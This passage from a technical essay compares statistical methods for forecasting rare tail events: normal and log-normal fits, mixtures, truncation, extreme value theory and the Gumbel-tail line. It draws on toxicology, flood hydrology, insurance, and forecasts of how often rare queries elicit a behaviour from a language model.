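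A better test statistic can help only to a limited extent. Suppose the true curve departs from the normal only beyond Q(10,000). About 90% of samples of 1,000 contain no score from that region, and those samples look exactly as they would if the normal were correct. Any test with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore detect the difference at most 15% of the time. Plots and tests aimed at the tail make better use of the few high scores available, but they can't make up for missing ones. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) finds that estimating the probability of an equally rare event takes more data when the inputs are heavy-tailed than when they are light-tailed.

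Overall tests also measure absolute differences in probability, while the accuracy of a tail forecast depends on ratios. Orlov, in *Logistic distribution*, gives a version of the logistic that stays within 0.01 of the normal everywhere, closer than the version with a matching standard deviation. Yet its one-in-100,000 value is 6.8 standard deviations of the normal above the mean, which is even further from the correct 4.26 than the matching version's value.

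Bowling and colleagues' own formula, which adds a cubic term to the logistic, matches the normal cumulative curve to within 0.00014 at every point, accurate enough to replace a printed table. But at five standard deviations it gives a tail frequency of one in 20 million, while the normal's is one in 3.5 million. At six, the formula's tail frequency is too low by a factor of 60.

Toxicologists have had the same problem with real data. A committee of the US National Research Council proposed estimating the risk from low doses of a chemical by assuming that people's threshold doses, the smallest doses that harm them, follow a log-normal distribution. The estimate then depends on the lower tail, which represents the most sensitive people. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009), in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, compared the log-normal for the committee's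 example, sodium azide, with a gamma distribution, another common curve for positive quantities. The two agree closely through most of the observable range, but at the dose where the log-normal gives a risk of one in 100,000, the gamma gives one in 100.

Crump and colleagues then fitted three curves to 198 data sets on how people's bodies absorb and process chemicals. They compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A shifted log-gamma curve scored best for 83 data sets, the gamma for 77 and the log-normal for 38, but in most cases the differences were very small. Data sets of this kind therefore can't be used to choose between curves whose forecasts differ a thousandfold, and the results don't establish that the gamma is the right curve for sodium azide. In theoretical examples where Crump and colleagues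 knew the true distribution, the log-normal matched it well for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but overestimated the low-dose risk in some cases and underestimated it in others. In one example it gave a risk of one in 100 million when the true risk was one in 100,000.

### Averaging over an uncertain spread

Equal overestimates and underestimates of σ cancel out in the quantiles Q(n) of a normal curve, which are linear in σ, but not in its tail frequencies. In *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, Taleb (2012) considers a threshold four standard deviations above the mean, when the true σ is equally likely to be 20% higher or 20% lower than estimated. If it is higher, the threshold is only 3.33 standard deviations away and the event is 14 times as frequent as forecast. If it is lower, the threshold is five standard deviations away and the event almost never happens. The average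 of the two frequencies is about seven times the original forecast, because the frequency can rise many times over but can't fall below zero.

In general, averaging raises the expected frequency wherever S is a convex function of σ, meaning that its graph curves upwards. For a normal curve the second derivative is

d²S/dσ² = φ(z)·z(z² − 2)/σ²,

where φ is the standard normal density. It is positive for any threshold more than √2, or about 1.4, standard deviations above the mean. Closer in, uncertainty about σ slightly lowers the expected frequency. Taleb's *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) extends the argument to other parameters. If the tail follows a power law and its exponent is uncertain, the heaviest tail among the candidates eventually dominates the average, however improbable that candidate is.

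The Student t correction in the previous section is a mild form of this averaging, covering only the uncertainty from having m observations. Taleb also considers the possibility that the σ governing future events may differ from the one that governed the sample, which more past data can't rule out. The estimate of how far σ might be off could itself be wrong, and so could the estimate of that error. Taleb models each layer of error as multiplying σ by 1 + a or 1 − a with equal probability. Five layers with an a of only 1% raise the frequency by 2% at three standard deviations, 16% at five, and sevenfold at ten. With an a of 10%, the frequency at five standard deviations goes up 146-fold.

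Taleb's conclusion that forecasters should give up the normal distribution almost entirely, in favour of power laws, goes further than his argument supports. That conclusion relies on the error rate staying the same through endless layers, which makes the variance infinite. If the error rate starts at 20% and each layer's rate is 10% smaller than the last, the variance ends up only about a quarter larger. Nobody can measure the error rates of the higher layers, so the choice between these cases is a judgement. The single-layer result assumes only that σ might be wrong, and it is enough to show that a forecast made from one best estimate of σ will understate far-tail frequencies on average.

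Allowing for uncertainty in σ does not correct for assuming a distribution with the wrong shape. In the running example, averaging over a σ that could be 10% too high or too low raises the forecast frequency of queries with p above 0.5 from one in 120 billion to about one in 4 billion. If the scores are logistic, the true frequency is one in 200,000.

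## Why real tails depart from the fitted curve, and in which direction

Real scores depart from a fitted normal or log-normal for several reasons, and more than one can affect the same data. Most of them make the baseline understate the tail, but some make it overstate the tail.

### The central limit theorem describes the centre

By the central limit theorem, a sum of small independent effects approaches a normal distribution at any fixed distance from the mean as the number of effects grows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this at distances that grow with the number of effects. The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér, who worked on insurance, needed to know how large the error was for rare, very large totals, and he calculated it in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938).

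Take k independent effects with the same distribution and a skewness of γ. Skewness measures lopsidedness, and is positive when the longer side is on the right. At z standard deviations above the mean of the sum,

true frequency ÷ normal frequency ≈ exp(γz³/(6√k)),

for z up to about the size of k^(1/6). The result depends on what mathematicians now call Cramér's condition. If Y is a single effect, the average of e^(hY) must be finite for every h in some interval around zero, which means that the tails of Y must fall at least as fast as an exponential curve.

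The normal curve is accurate while z is small compared with k^(1/6), because the exponent is then close to zero. Much further out, the ratio tends to infinity if the skewness is positive and to zero if it is negative. The accurate range widens very slowly as k grows, since doubling it takes 64 times as many effects. The value of k^(1/6) is 2.2 when k is 100 and 3.2 when k is 1,000.

For example, the sum of 100 effects that each follow an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations about once in 6,200 trials. That is five times as often as the normal curve predicts. The sum falls more than four standard deviations below its mean only once in 675,000 trials, so the normal curve overstates the frequency at that end by a factor of 21. With 10,000 effects, the sum exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations only 23% more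 often than the normal curve predicts.

Effects with power-law tails and log-normal effects both break Cramér's condition. According to *Extreme deviations and applications* (Frisch and Sornette, 1997), a very large sum usually comes from many moderately large effects of about equal size when the tails of the effects fall fast enough, but from a single huge effect when the tails follow a power law. In the power-law case, the sum also has a power-law tail, so the normal curve understates it far enough out, however many effects there are.

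A log-normal describes a product, so the same results apply to the logarithms of its factors. Redner (1990) stresses in *Random multiplicative processes* how differently products and sums behave. A Clark University teaching page of the same name, based on that article, uses factors equally likely to be 2 or ½. After 20 factors, the most probable product is 1, but the average product is 1.25²⁰, or about 87. Outcomes with at least 16 doublings have a combined probability of 0.6% but account for 63% of that average.

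The average of a product therefore depends on its tail, where the log-normal is least reliable. A log-normal with the correct mean and standard deviation for the logarithms gives an average of 122 instead of 87. With 100 factors, the log-normal fits the centre better, but its average is 5.5 times too high. *Multifractality of Drop Breakup in Air-blast Nozzle Atomization Process* reports a similar pattern for spray droplets, where a log-normal model matches the centre very well but the theorem behind it doesn't extend to rare events.

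### Mixed populations

A mixture of groups of observations usually isn't normal, even if each group is exactly normal. In one example, 99% of scores come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 1% come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The statistician John Tukey made this "contaminated normal" a standard example in 1960.

The variance of the mixture is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08, so the fitted σ is 1.039. The true and forecast frequencies above a score x are

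S(x) = 0.99·[1 − Φ(x)] + 0.01·[1 − Φ(x/3)] and 1 − Φ(x/1.039).

| Threshold | Forecast frequency | True frequency | True ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 40 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1 in 514 | 1 in 342 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 16,900 | 1 in 1,060 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 2,090 | 640 |
| 6 | 1 in 258 million | 1 in 4,400 | 59,000 |

The wide group contains 97% of the scores above 4 but contributes only 8% of the variance, so it raises the fitted σ by 4%. The true and fitted cumulative curves differ by less than 0.008 everywhere, which is far too little for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect in 1,000 scores. A test based on kurtosis would often detect the difference, however, because the mixture has a kurtosis of 4.6.

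Rivers produce mixtures of this kind because their floods have different causes. In the Sierra Nevada of California, winter rain causes most of the peak flows at lower elevations and spring snowmelt most of those higher up. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, some floods come from hurricanes and others from ordinary storms. *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), the current US federal guidance known as Bulletin 17C, suggests fitting a separate curve to each type of flood and then combining the curves, if the causes are clearly distinct and independent. Some records are too short to split this way.

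Insurance losses can also combine ordinary claims with a few from a much heavier-tailed source. Bee and Santi (2025) write in *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models* that the log-normal usually fits the body of such data but "often decays too fast" for the largest observations. They propose adding a second curve with a power-law tail. In one illustration, 90% of losses come from a log-normal with a median of 1 and a σ of 0.5, and the other 10% come from a distribution with the survival function (1 + x/14)⁻⁴.

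A single log-normal fitted to all the losses in that mixture would put Q(100,000) at about 21, but the true value is 126. About one loss in 370 would exceed the forecast value, instead of the intended one in 100,000. Bee and Santi chose these parameters to illustrate the model, so the size of the error is only an example.

If normal groups share a mean, the fit always understates the tail far enough out. The fitted variance is a weighted average of the groups' variances, so it is smaller than the variance of the widest group, which produces the most extreme scores. If the means differ, the distance between the groups also increases the fitted σ, and this can make the fit overstate the tail. Take two equal groups, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −2 and +2. The fitted σ is 2.24, which puts one score in 274 above 6, but the true frequency is about one in 63,000. A forecaster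 who plotted these scores would see two humps and would probably not fit one normal curve to them.

### Ordinary observations determine the fit

More data do not correct these errors, because nearly all the new observations come from the bulk. With 1,000 scores from the contaminated normal, the standard error of the fitted σ is about 3%. With a million scores it is 0.1%, and the forecast frequency above 6 settles very close to one in 258 million, even though about 230 of those million scores would be above 6.

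The survey *Robust Estimation* shows why robust methods, which limit the influence of unusual observations, are useful for describing the bulk. If the wide group makes up 10% of the scores, the ordinary mean is only about 70% efficient, so it needs considerably more data than the best method to reach the same precision. The ordinary variance loses even more efficiency. A trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values, stays above 95% efficiency.

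But applying a robust method to high scores can make a tail forecast worse, because it gives less weight to the unusual high scores, which are the best evidence about the tail. In the 1% mixture, an estimate of σ that ignored the wide group would be 1, and the forecast frequency above 6 would drop to one in a billion.

An unusually low value can raise the forecast of extreme highs, because taking logarithms spreads out small values. On the log scale, a flow of 10 cubic feet per second is as far below 1,000 as 100,000 is above it. A low value reduces the fitted mean, which lowers the forecast, and increases the fitted σ, which raises it. Under a log-normal, the net effect is to raise the estimated 100-year flood if the value is more than about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and to lower it if the value is closer to the mean. In a 50-year record, changing one year from typical to almost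 dry, five standard deviations below the mean of the others, would raise the forecast by about 0.4σ on the log scale, which is an increase of about 22% in the estimated flood if σ is 0.5 in natural logarithms.

US agencies fit annual peak flows with a log-Pearson type III distribution, which extends the log-normal with a third parameter for the skewness of the logarithms. A very low peak makes the estimated skewness more negative, which bends the upper end of the curve downwards, although its overall effect can raise or lower that end. Very low peaks are common in dry regions, where water seeping into the riverbed can leave a year with little or no flow. On Orestimba Creek in California, 12 of 82 annual peaks were zero.

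Bulletin 17C uses the multiple Grubbs–Beck test to find low floods that could distort the upper tail. The test starts at the median and moves towards the lowest flood, calculating the probability that a normal sample of logarithms would have a value that low at the same rank. If the probability is below 0.5%, it flags that flood and every lower one. It then works back up towards the median, flagging more floods as long as the probability stays below 10%. The fitting method treats the flagged floods as being somewhere below a threshold. Those years still count as years without a large flood, but the exact sizes of their floods no longer affect the curve.

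Cohn, Barth and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Recommended Revisions to Bulletin 17B*, tested the procedure on 82 river records. At 13 sites it flagged more than a quarter of the annual peaks, which some hydrologists considered excessive. Cohn and colleagues therefore repeated those fits with the test restricted to the lowest quarter, so that more low floods influenced the curve. The estimated 100-year flood rose at nine sites and fell at four, with changes from −20% to +58%.

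The largest increase was at Arroyo Mocho in California, where the restricted test flagged one flood instead of 19. The estimate rose from 2,440 to 3,860 cubic feet per second, although the large floods on record were the same. Cohn and colleagues judged by eye from the plot that the original fit agreed much better with the eight largest floods. The size of the change shows how much the lowest floods can affect an estimate of the highest.

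### Records with a reporting limit

A log-normal fit can understate the tail even when the quantity really is log-normal, if small values are missing from the data. Banks, for example, often record losses from fraud, mistakes and system failures only above a reporting limit. Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly calculated the effect of ignoring this limit and fitting an ordinary log-normal to the recorded losses (*Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk*, 2007).

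Let L be the reporting limit, and let μ and σ be the true parameters. Define

t = (ln L − μ)/σ and A = φ(t)/(1 − Φ(t)).

With a large enough sample, the fitted parameters approach

μ + Aσ and σ√(1 − A(A − t)).

A is the average of a standard normal variable above t, so it is greater than t. The square root is therefore less than 1, and the fit always understates σ. The fitted σ is 3% too low if the limit removes the lowest 1% of losses, 16% too low if it removes the lowest 10%, and 40% too low if it removes the lowest half.

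The fitted mean is too high, which partly offsets the effect of a fitted σ that is too low. At high quantiles, the error in σ usually has the larger effect. Luo and colleagues found that the fit understates the one-in-100 loss unless more than 66% of losses are missing, and the one-in-1,000 loss unless more than 92% are. With 10% missing and a σ of 2, the fitted one-in-1,000 loss is 44% too low.

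Under the international rules known as Basel II, a bank had to hold enough capital to cover its total annual loss in all but one year in 1,000. Ignoring the reporting limit makes the estimate of that total too low, because the fit understates large losses and the count leaves out small ones. Luo and colleagues found shortfalls of up to about 35% with a σ of 1, and of more than 50% with a σ of 2 when the bank recorded ten or more losses a year.

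The correct method is to divide the log-normal density by the probability of exceeding L before fitting by maximum likelihood, but this can give unstable or implausible parameters when L is high. Some analysts instead subtract L from every loss and fit a log-normal to the remainders. This usually overstates the annual total, by as much as 100% when σ is 1 but mostly by less than 10% when σ is 2.

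A bank can't rely on the subtraction method to overstate the total and so make it hold more capital. In an example with 62 simulated losses, the subtraction method gave a higher estimate than the correct method when Luo and colleagues treated the fitted parameters as exact, but a lower one when they allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. The subtraction method had smaller fitting errors, so allowing for uncertainty raised its estimate by less.

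### When the fit overstates the tail

A normal curve has no upper limit, but many real quantities do. Cramér pointed out that if each effect in a sum is bounded, the sum is bounded too, and the true frequency beyond its maximum is zero. The fitted curve can overstate the tail well before that point. For example, the sum of twelve random numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. Its distribution is so close to normal in the middle that programmers once used it to generate normal random numbers. Yet the normal curve overstates the frequency of sums more than four standard deviations above the mean by a factor of 3.7, and more than five by a factor of 137.

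Products have the same problem. The product of twenty factors, each either 2 or ½, cannot exceed 2²⁰ (about a million), but the matching log-normal gives a one-in-258,000 chance of exceeding it.

A log-normal also overstates the upper tail when the logarithms of the data are skewed to the left. Exponential data, such as waiting times between random events, are an example, since their logarithms have a skewness of −1.14. If the average waiting time is 1, the true one-in-100,000 value is 11.5, but a log-normal fitted to the logarithms gives 133. At one in 1,000, the true value is 6.9 and the log-normal gives 30.

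Multiplying several such quantities together reduces the skewness but doesn't remove the error. Frisch and Sornette show that a product of k positive factors, each with a tail like a normal curve's, has a density that falls roughly as exp(−C·k·X^(2/k)), where C is a constant. This stretched exponential falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential when k is greater than 2, but for every k it eventually falls faster than a log-normal.

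Left skew in the logarithms has the opposite effect at the lower end, where it makes the log-normal understate the tail. The log-normal puts one in 100,000 of the same waiting times below 0.0024, but about one in 420 is that short. The gamma distribution that Crump and colleagues compared with the log-normal also has left-skewed logarithms, and their low-dose estimates depended on its lower tail. The elicitation baseline depends on the lower tail too, because the dangerous queries have the smallest values of −log p. If the logarithms of −log p are skewed left, the elicitation scores ψ are skewed right, and the baseline understates the danger.

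Averaging independent scores improves the normal curve's fit, whether the curve overstated or understated the tail before. The average of k scores has 1/√k the skewness of a single score and 1/k the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3). For single scores from the contaminated normal, the true frequency above four fitted standard deviations is 27 times the forecast, but for averages of 100 scores, the true frequency above the corresponding point is only 17% higher than the forecast.

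Totals of many losses behave the same way. Luo and colleagues found that with about a million losses a year, a normal curve approximated the one-in-1,000 annual total well, even though the individual losses were log-normal. But log-normal losses do not meet Cramér's condition, so the approximation would still fail far enough into the tail. A good forecast of an average or total also does not guarantee a good forecast of the worst single observation.

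### A rule for the direction of the error

Let S be the probability of exceeding a given score. Beyond a score common enough for the sample to confirm the forecast frequency, the fit understates the tail if the true log S falls more slowly than the fitted log S, and overstates it if the true log S falls faster. For a fitted normal, log S is roughly −z²/2 at z standard deviations above the mean, so it falls by about z for each further standard deviation.

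When log density is plotted against the logarithm of the quantity, a log-normal is a parabola and a power law is a straight line, so the power law eventually falls more slowly. An exponential tail eventually falls faster than the parabola on this plot. It falls more slowly than the parabola when the forecaster fits a normal to the raw scores, as with the logistic scores in the previous section, because it is a straight line on that scale. The direction of the error can also change along the tail. Losses might follow a power law up to a physical or contractual limit, in which case the log-normal would understate the probability of large losses below the limit and overstate the probability of losses above it.

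The fitted curve can fall far more steeply than the real tail. In the contaminated normal, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 divides the forecast frequency by 79 but the true frequency by only 2.

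## Fitting only the highest observations

A forecaster can instead estimate how fast the tail falls by fitting only the highest observations. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that the accuracy of such methods depends on the number of high observations they use, which is much smaller than the sample size. With so few observations, the forecaster needs good reasons for the choice of curve, and two theorems provide them.

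### Two theorems about extremes

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns M_k, the highest of k independent observations from one distribution. M_k tends to rise as k grows, so the theorem first shifts it by a constant b_k and divides it by a positive constant a_k. Suppose that for some choice of these constants, (M_k − b_k)/a_k approaches a fixed distribution that is not just a single point. Then that distribution must have the form

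G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)),

or exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)) when ξ = 0, which is the Gumbel distribution. The central limit theorem plays a similar role for averages. From here on, σ is the scale of an extreme-value distribution, and the baseline's σ appears in words, as the standard deviation.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns excesses, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold u. It gives

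P(X − u > y, given X > u) = S(u + y)/S(u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. The right-hand side is the survival function of the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). The approximation improves as u rises, and σ may change with u, but ξ does not. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026) points out that this theorem has the same premise as the first and the same shape parameter.

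The generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) for excesses over a threshold u can be derived from the generalized extreme value distribution G(x) for the maximum of k observations. If S(x) is the chance that one observation exceeds x, the chance that all k independent observations stay below x is (1 − S(x))^k, or about e^(−kS(x)) when S(x) is small. Setting this equal to G(x) gives S(x) ≈ (1/k)(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ). The chance that an observation above u exceeds it by more than y is S(u + y)/S(u), which is approximately the tail of a GPD with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(u − μ).

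Both theorems assume that the observations are independent, that they come from one distribution, and that the limit exists. Summaries sometimes omit the last condition, as *On Choice of Hyper-parameter in Extreme Value Theory based on Machine Learning* (2021) does. Most textbook distributions for continuous quantities meet that condition, but Poisson counts and quantities with the extremely heavy tail S(x) = 1/log x do not. Neither theorem establishes how high u has to be for the approximation to be good.

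### The generalized Pareto procedure

The second theorem leads to a forecast in four steps.

1. Choose a threshold u, and count the k observations out of m that exceed it.
2. Subtract u from each of them to get the excesses y₁, …, y_k. Find the σ and ξ that make these excesses most probable, by minimising k·log σ + (1 + 1/ξ)·Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).
3. Estimate the survival function above u as S(x) = (k/m)·(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).
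4. Set S(x) equal to 1/n and solve for x, which gives Q(n) = u + (σ/ξ)·((nk/m)^ξ − 1), or Q(n) = u + σ·log(nk/m) when ξ = 0.

A threshold that is too low includes observations from the bulk in the fit, while one that is too high leaves few excesses. In *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data*, Janotti, Pedroso de Lima and Henriques-Rodrigues (2026) describe choosing the threshold as an open problem.

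The developer's 1,000 elicitation scores follow a logistic distribution. About 50 of them exceed u = −2.19, and the scale of their excesses is about 0.28. The forecast for one query in 100,000 then depends mostly on ξ.

| ξ | Q(100,000) as ψ | Q(100,000) as p | Highest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.58 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 0.81 | 1 |

The true value is 0.43, so ξ = 0 gives almost exactly the right answer. But the standard error of ξ from 50 excesses is about 0.14, so a developer could easily have estimated any of these three values of ξ. The log-normal baseline's forecast of 0.09 is lower than the forecasts from all three.

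### What the sign of ξ implies

A positive ξ means that the tail is a power law, with S falling in proportion to x^(−1/ξ) at high values. Far enough into the tail, an event that is ten times rarer is 10^ξ times as large. The variance is infinite if ξ is at least ½, and the mean is infinite if ξ is at least 1. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) describes large marine liability claims for which ξ appears to lie between 0.8 and 1.1. The mean claim may therefore be infinite, in which case an insurer can't base a premium on it.

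When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and each tenfold drop in the event's probability adds 2.3σ to its size. A negative ξ means the quantity has an upper limit, at u + σ/|ξ|. In the table, ξ = −0.1 would mean that no query could produce the behaviour more than 58% of the time, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 50 excesses.

The sign of the shape parameter ξ also depends on the scale of measurement, so an estimate of ξ is hard to interpret unless that scale is clear. If a quantity has a power-law tail with shape ξ, its logarithm has an exponential tail, with shape zero and scale parameter ξ. The logistic ψ scores have a shape of zero, but for the same queries log p has a shape of about −0.28, because log p can't exceed zero.

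### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues use a simpler procedure that in effect fixes ξ at zero. They assume that log S is a straight line in the score near the top of the sample and beyond it:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

To find the line, they rank the m scores from highest to lowest and estimate S at each of the top ten. The i-th highest score gets a survival probability of i/(m + 1), so the highest of 1,000 gets 1/1,001 and the tenth gets 10/1,001. Ordinary least squares regression of log S on the score then gives the slope a, which is negative, and the intercept b. At Q(n) the survival probability is 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and the forecast is

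Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues' formula has a minus sign in front of b that doesn't follow from the previous line of their derivation.

For the logistic example, suppose that each of the ten highest scores has exactly the tail probability expected for its rank, so that the scores run from −1.73 for the tenth to −1.10 for the first. The regression gives a = −3.61 and b = −10.87, and the forecast for one query in 100,000 is (11.51 − 10.87)/3.61 = 0.18 (p = 0.43). With the printed sign, the forecast would be 6.19 (p = 0.998).

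Converting the line from ψ back to p gives −log p = e^(b/a)·n^(1/a), a power law in the number of queries n. With this slope, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by 0.53.

Fixing ξ removes the parameter that caused the wide range of GPD forecasts above, but it introduces a systematic error if the tail is not exponential. For instance, a line with the correct slope at one in 1,000 understates the frequency of the one-in-100,000 event by a factor of 57 if the true ξ is 0.25, and overstates it by a factor of 6.5 if the true ξ is −0.25.

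### Where to plot the highest scores

i/(m + 1) is a plotting position, an estimate of how rare the i-th highest observation is. Jones and colleagues don't state which rule they use, but Schwarzer and Niekum found that this rule matches the points and the line in Jones and colleagues' main figure. The choice of rule matters because nobody knows the true rarity of a sample's highest score. For the highest of 1,000 scores, it lies between one in 334 and one in 19,500 with 90% probability.

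Makkonen argues in *Bringing closure to the plotting position controversy* that i/(m + 1) is the only correct plotting position, whatever the distribution, and that analysts should abandon the others. *Comments on “Plotting Positions in Extreme Value Analysis”*, a reply to an earlier paper by Makkonen, defends positions that depend on the distribution.

Makkonen is right that the survival probability S at the i-th highest of m observations averages i/(m + 1). But a Gumbel-tail forecast uses log S, and the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average. For the highest of 1,000 scores, −log S averages 7.49, which corresponds to a probability of one in 1,782, but the rule plots that score at one in 1,001. Treating the top scores as more common than they typically are makes forecasts for rarer scores too high on average.

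The direction of the regression adds to this bias. Regressing log S on the score, as Jones and colleagues do, gives higher forecasts beyond the data than regressing the score on log S. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the combined effect for an exactly exponential tail. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the expected worst case of a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one, so a developer who asks about 100,000 queries would on average get a forecast suited to 460,000.

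In 1963, the meteorologist Irving Gringorten proposed the plotting position (i − 0.44)/(m + 0.12), which removes most of the bias. It plots the highest of 1,000 scores at one in 1,786. Schwarzer and Niekum also derive corrections that remove the bias completely for a straight tail, but these depend on the number of scores in the fit.

Removing the bias still leaves most of the error. For a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, Schwarzer and Niekum give a mean squared error of 10.4, of which 1.0 comes from the bias, 1.6 from chance variation in the deployment, and 7.8 from chance variation in the ten test scores. Errors are measured in units of the tail's scale, the distance over which the frequency falls by a factor of e. The root-mean-square error is 3.2 scales, equivalent to a factor of 25 in frequency, even though the tail in this calculation has exactly the shape that the method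 assumes.

### Reasons to expect a straight line

Jones and colleagues justify the straight line partly by analogy with the scaling laws of language-model training. As training continues, the logarithm of a model's average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. The loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Trying n queries and keeping the most successful one is also a kind of search, and more queries resemble more training. This suggests that

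−log(−log of the highest p among n queries) ≈ a′·log n + b′,

for some constants a′ and b′. The left-hand side is the highest elicitation score, and a highest score that grows in proportion to log n is what an exponential tail produces.

The analogy is a conjecture, which Jones and colleagues offer as intuition. Training adjusts the model using its errors, whereas independent queries don't affect one another. Training laws also describe an average over many texts, while the forecast concerns a single highest value. Jones and colleagues leave it to later work to test how well each type of extreme-value distribution fits. Their plots are better evidence than the analogy. When they estimated p by sampling answers, many, but not all, of the upper tails looked roughly straight.

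They also argue from the first theorem that if the highest score approaches a Gumbel distribution, log S must be approximately linear in the tail, even if the scores themselves do not follow a Gumbel distribution. This is true over a short stretch of the tail, but it doesn't justify extending one line indefinitely, as the normal distribution shows.

### The normal is in the Gumbel class

The normal and log-normal distributions both belong to the Gumbel class, the set of distributions whose maximum approaches the Gumbel distribution. Extreme value theory therefore gives no reason to reject the log-normal baseline, and a forecaster can cite the same theorem for using either a normal curve or a Gumbel-tail line.

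For a normal curve at u standard deviations above the mean,

S(u + y)/S(u) ≈ e^(−uy − y²/2).

A typical excess y is about 1/u, so when u is large, y²/2 is small compared with uy. That leaves e^(−uy), an exponential with a scale of 1/u, which is the second theorem with ξ = 0. But the scale shrinks as the threshold rises. The exact scale is 0.30 standard deviations at a threshold exceeded by one observation in 1,000, and 0.22 at one in 100,000. On a graph of log S, any short stretch of the normal's tail is nearly straight, but the tail gets steeper farther out.

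The constants for the first theorem show the same thing. Ma and Tian (2025) give the standard ones for the highest of n normal observations, M_n. The quantity √(2 log n)·(M_n − b_n) approaches the Gumbel distribution, where

b_n = √(2 log n) − log(4π log n)/(2√(2 log n)).

For n = 100,000, b_n is 4.28, close to the exact Q(n) of 4.26. The Gumbel's scale is 1/√(2 log n), which is 0.21 for this n and shrinks as n grows, so no single scale is right for all n.

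Convergence is also slow. Hall (1979), in *On the rate of convergence of normal extremes*, proved that even with the best constants, the largest gap between the distribution of M_n and the Gumbel shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n. Halving the gap therefore requires roughly squaring the sample size, for example from 1,000 observations to about a million. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, report that Hall's proof gives an upper bound of 3/log n on the gap, and that different constants reduce this bound to 1/log n. The smaller bound is 0.14 for 1,000 observations and still 0.05 for a billion. Both bounds apply to absolute differences in probability, so they provide little information about the ratio of tail frequencies.

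A log-normal converges even more slowly when its spread is wide, and it can look like a power law over the range that a sample covers. For example, if a log-normal quantity has a median of 1 and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, its one-in-1,000 value is 22. A GPD that matches its frequency, slope and curvature at that point has a ξ of 0.21 rather than zero. This GPD puts the one-in-100,000 value at 73, compared with the true value of 71. The two curves separate clearly only much further out. At one in a billion, the GPD gives 582 and the log-normal gives 403.

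If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 2, the matching ξ at one in 1,000 rises to 0.51. A power law with that ξ has infinite variance, but every log-normal has finite variance. An estimated ξ above zero and a good log-normal fit are therefore both weak evidence about which of the two distributions is correct.

Assuming ξ = 0 because the log-normal belongs to the Gumbel class would be a mistake here. In the first example, a straight line on the original scale with the right slope at one in 1,000 puts the one-in-100,000 value at 52 instead of 71, and understates the frequency of values above 71 by a factor of 19. The line is much more accurate if the forecaster takes logarithms first, because the only curvature it then misses is that of a normal tail.

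The theoretical ξ can mislead in other cases too. Albrecher and Beirlant note that cutting off a power law at a fixed maximum changes its ξ to −1, however high the maximum is. Data well below the maximum would still follow the power law closely. A forecast depends on the ξ that describes the tail between the data and Q(n), which may differ from the theoretical ξ.

### The cost of choosing wrongly

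Both methods are compatible with the theory, so a forecaster can compare what happens when each one is wrong. This comparison ignores sampling noise, so the Gumbel-tail line has exactly the right height and slope at one in 1,000, and the normal curve has exactly the right mean and standard deviation. The table gives each method's forecast for how often an event happens when its true frequency is one in 100,000.

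| True distribution | Gumbel-tail line | Normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Logistic | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9 billion |

If the scores are normal, the line overstates the frequency by a factor of 1.9. If they are logistic, the normal distribution understates it by a factor of about 90,000, as calculated earlier. In the running example, using the line when the scores are normal gives a p of 0.11 instead of 0.09, a far smaller error than the baseline makes when the scores are logistic.

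The line is wrong because the normal's tail keeps getting steeper while the line's slope stays fixed. At the one-in-1,000 value, the line falls by 3.37 in log S per standard deviation. Over the 1.17 standard deviations to the one-in-100,000 value, it falls to log S = −10.86. The true value is −11.51, so the line overstates the probability by a factor of e^0.65, or about 1.9.

The normal's much larger error depends on where its tail separates from the logistic's, and the logistic's quantiles are already well above the normal's at one in 1,000. If the scores had been normal up to one in 1,000 and followed the straight line only from there, the baseline would have understated the one-in-100,000 frequency by a factor of only 2.4. The danger is therefore in taking the tail's slope from the bulk of the scores when the highest scores show a different slope. Over this distance, a curved formula is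 not much riskier than a straight one.

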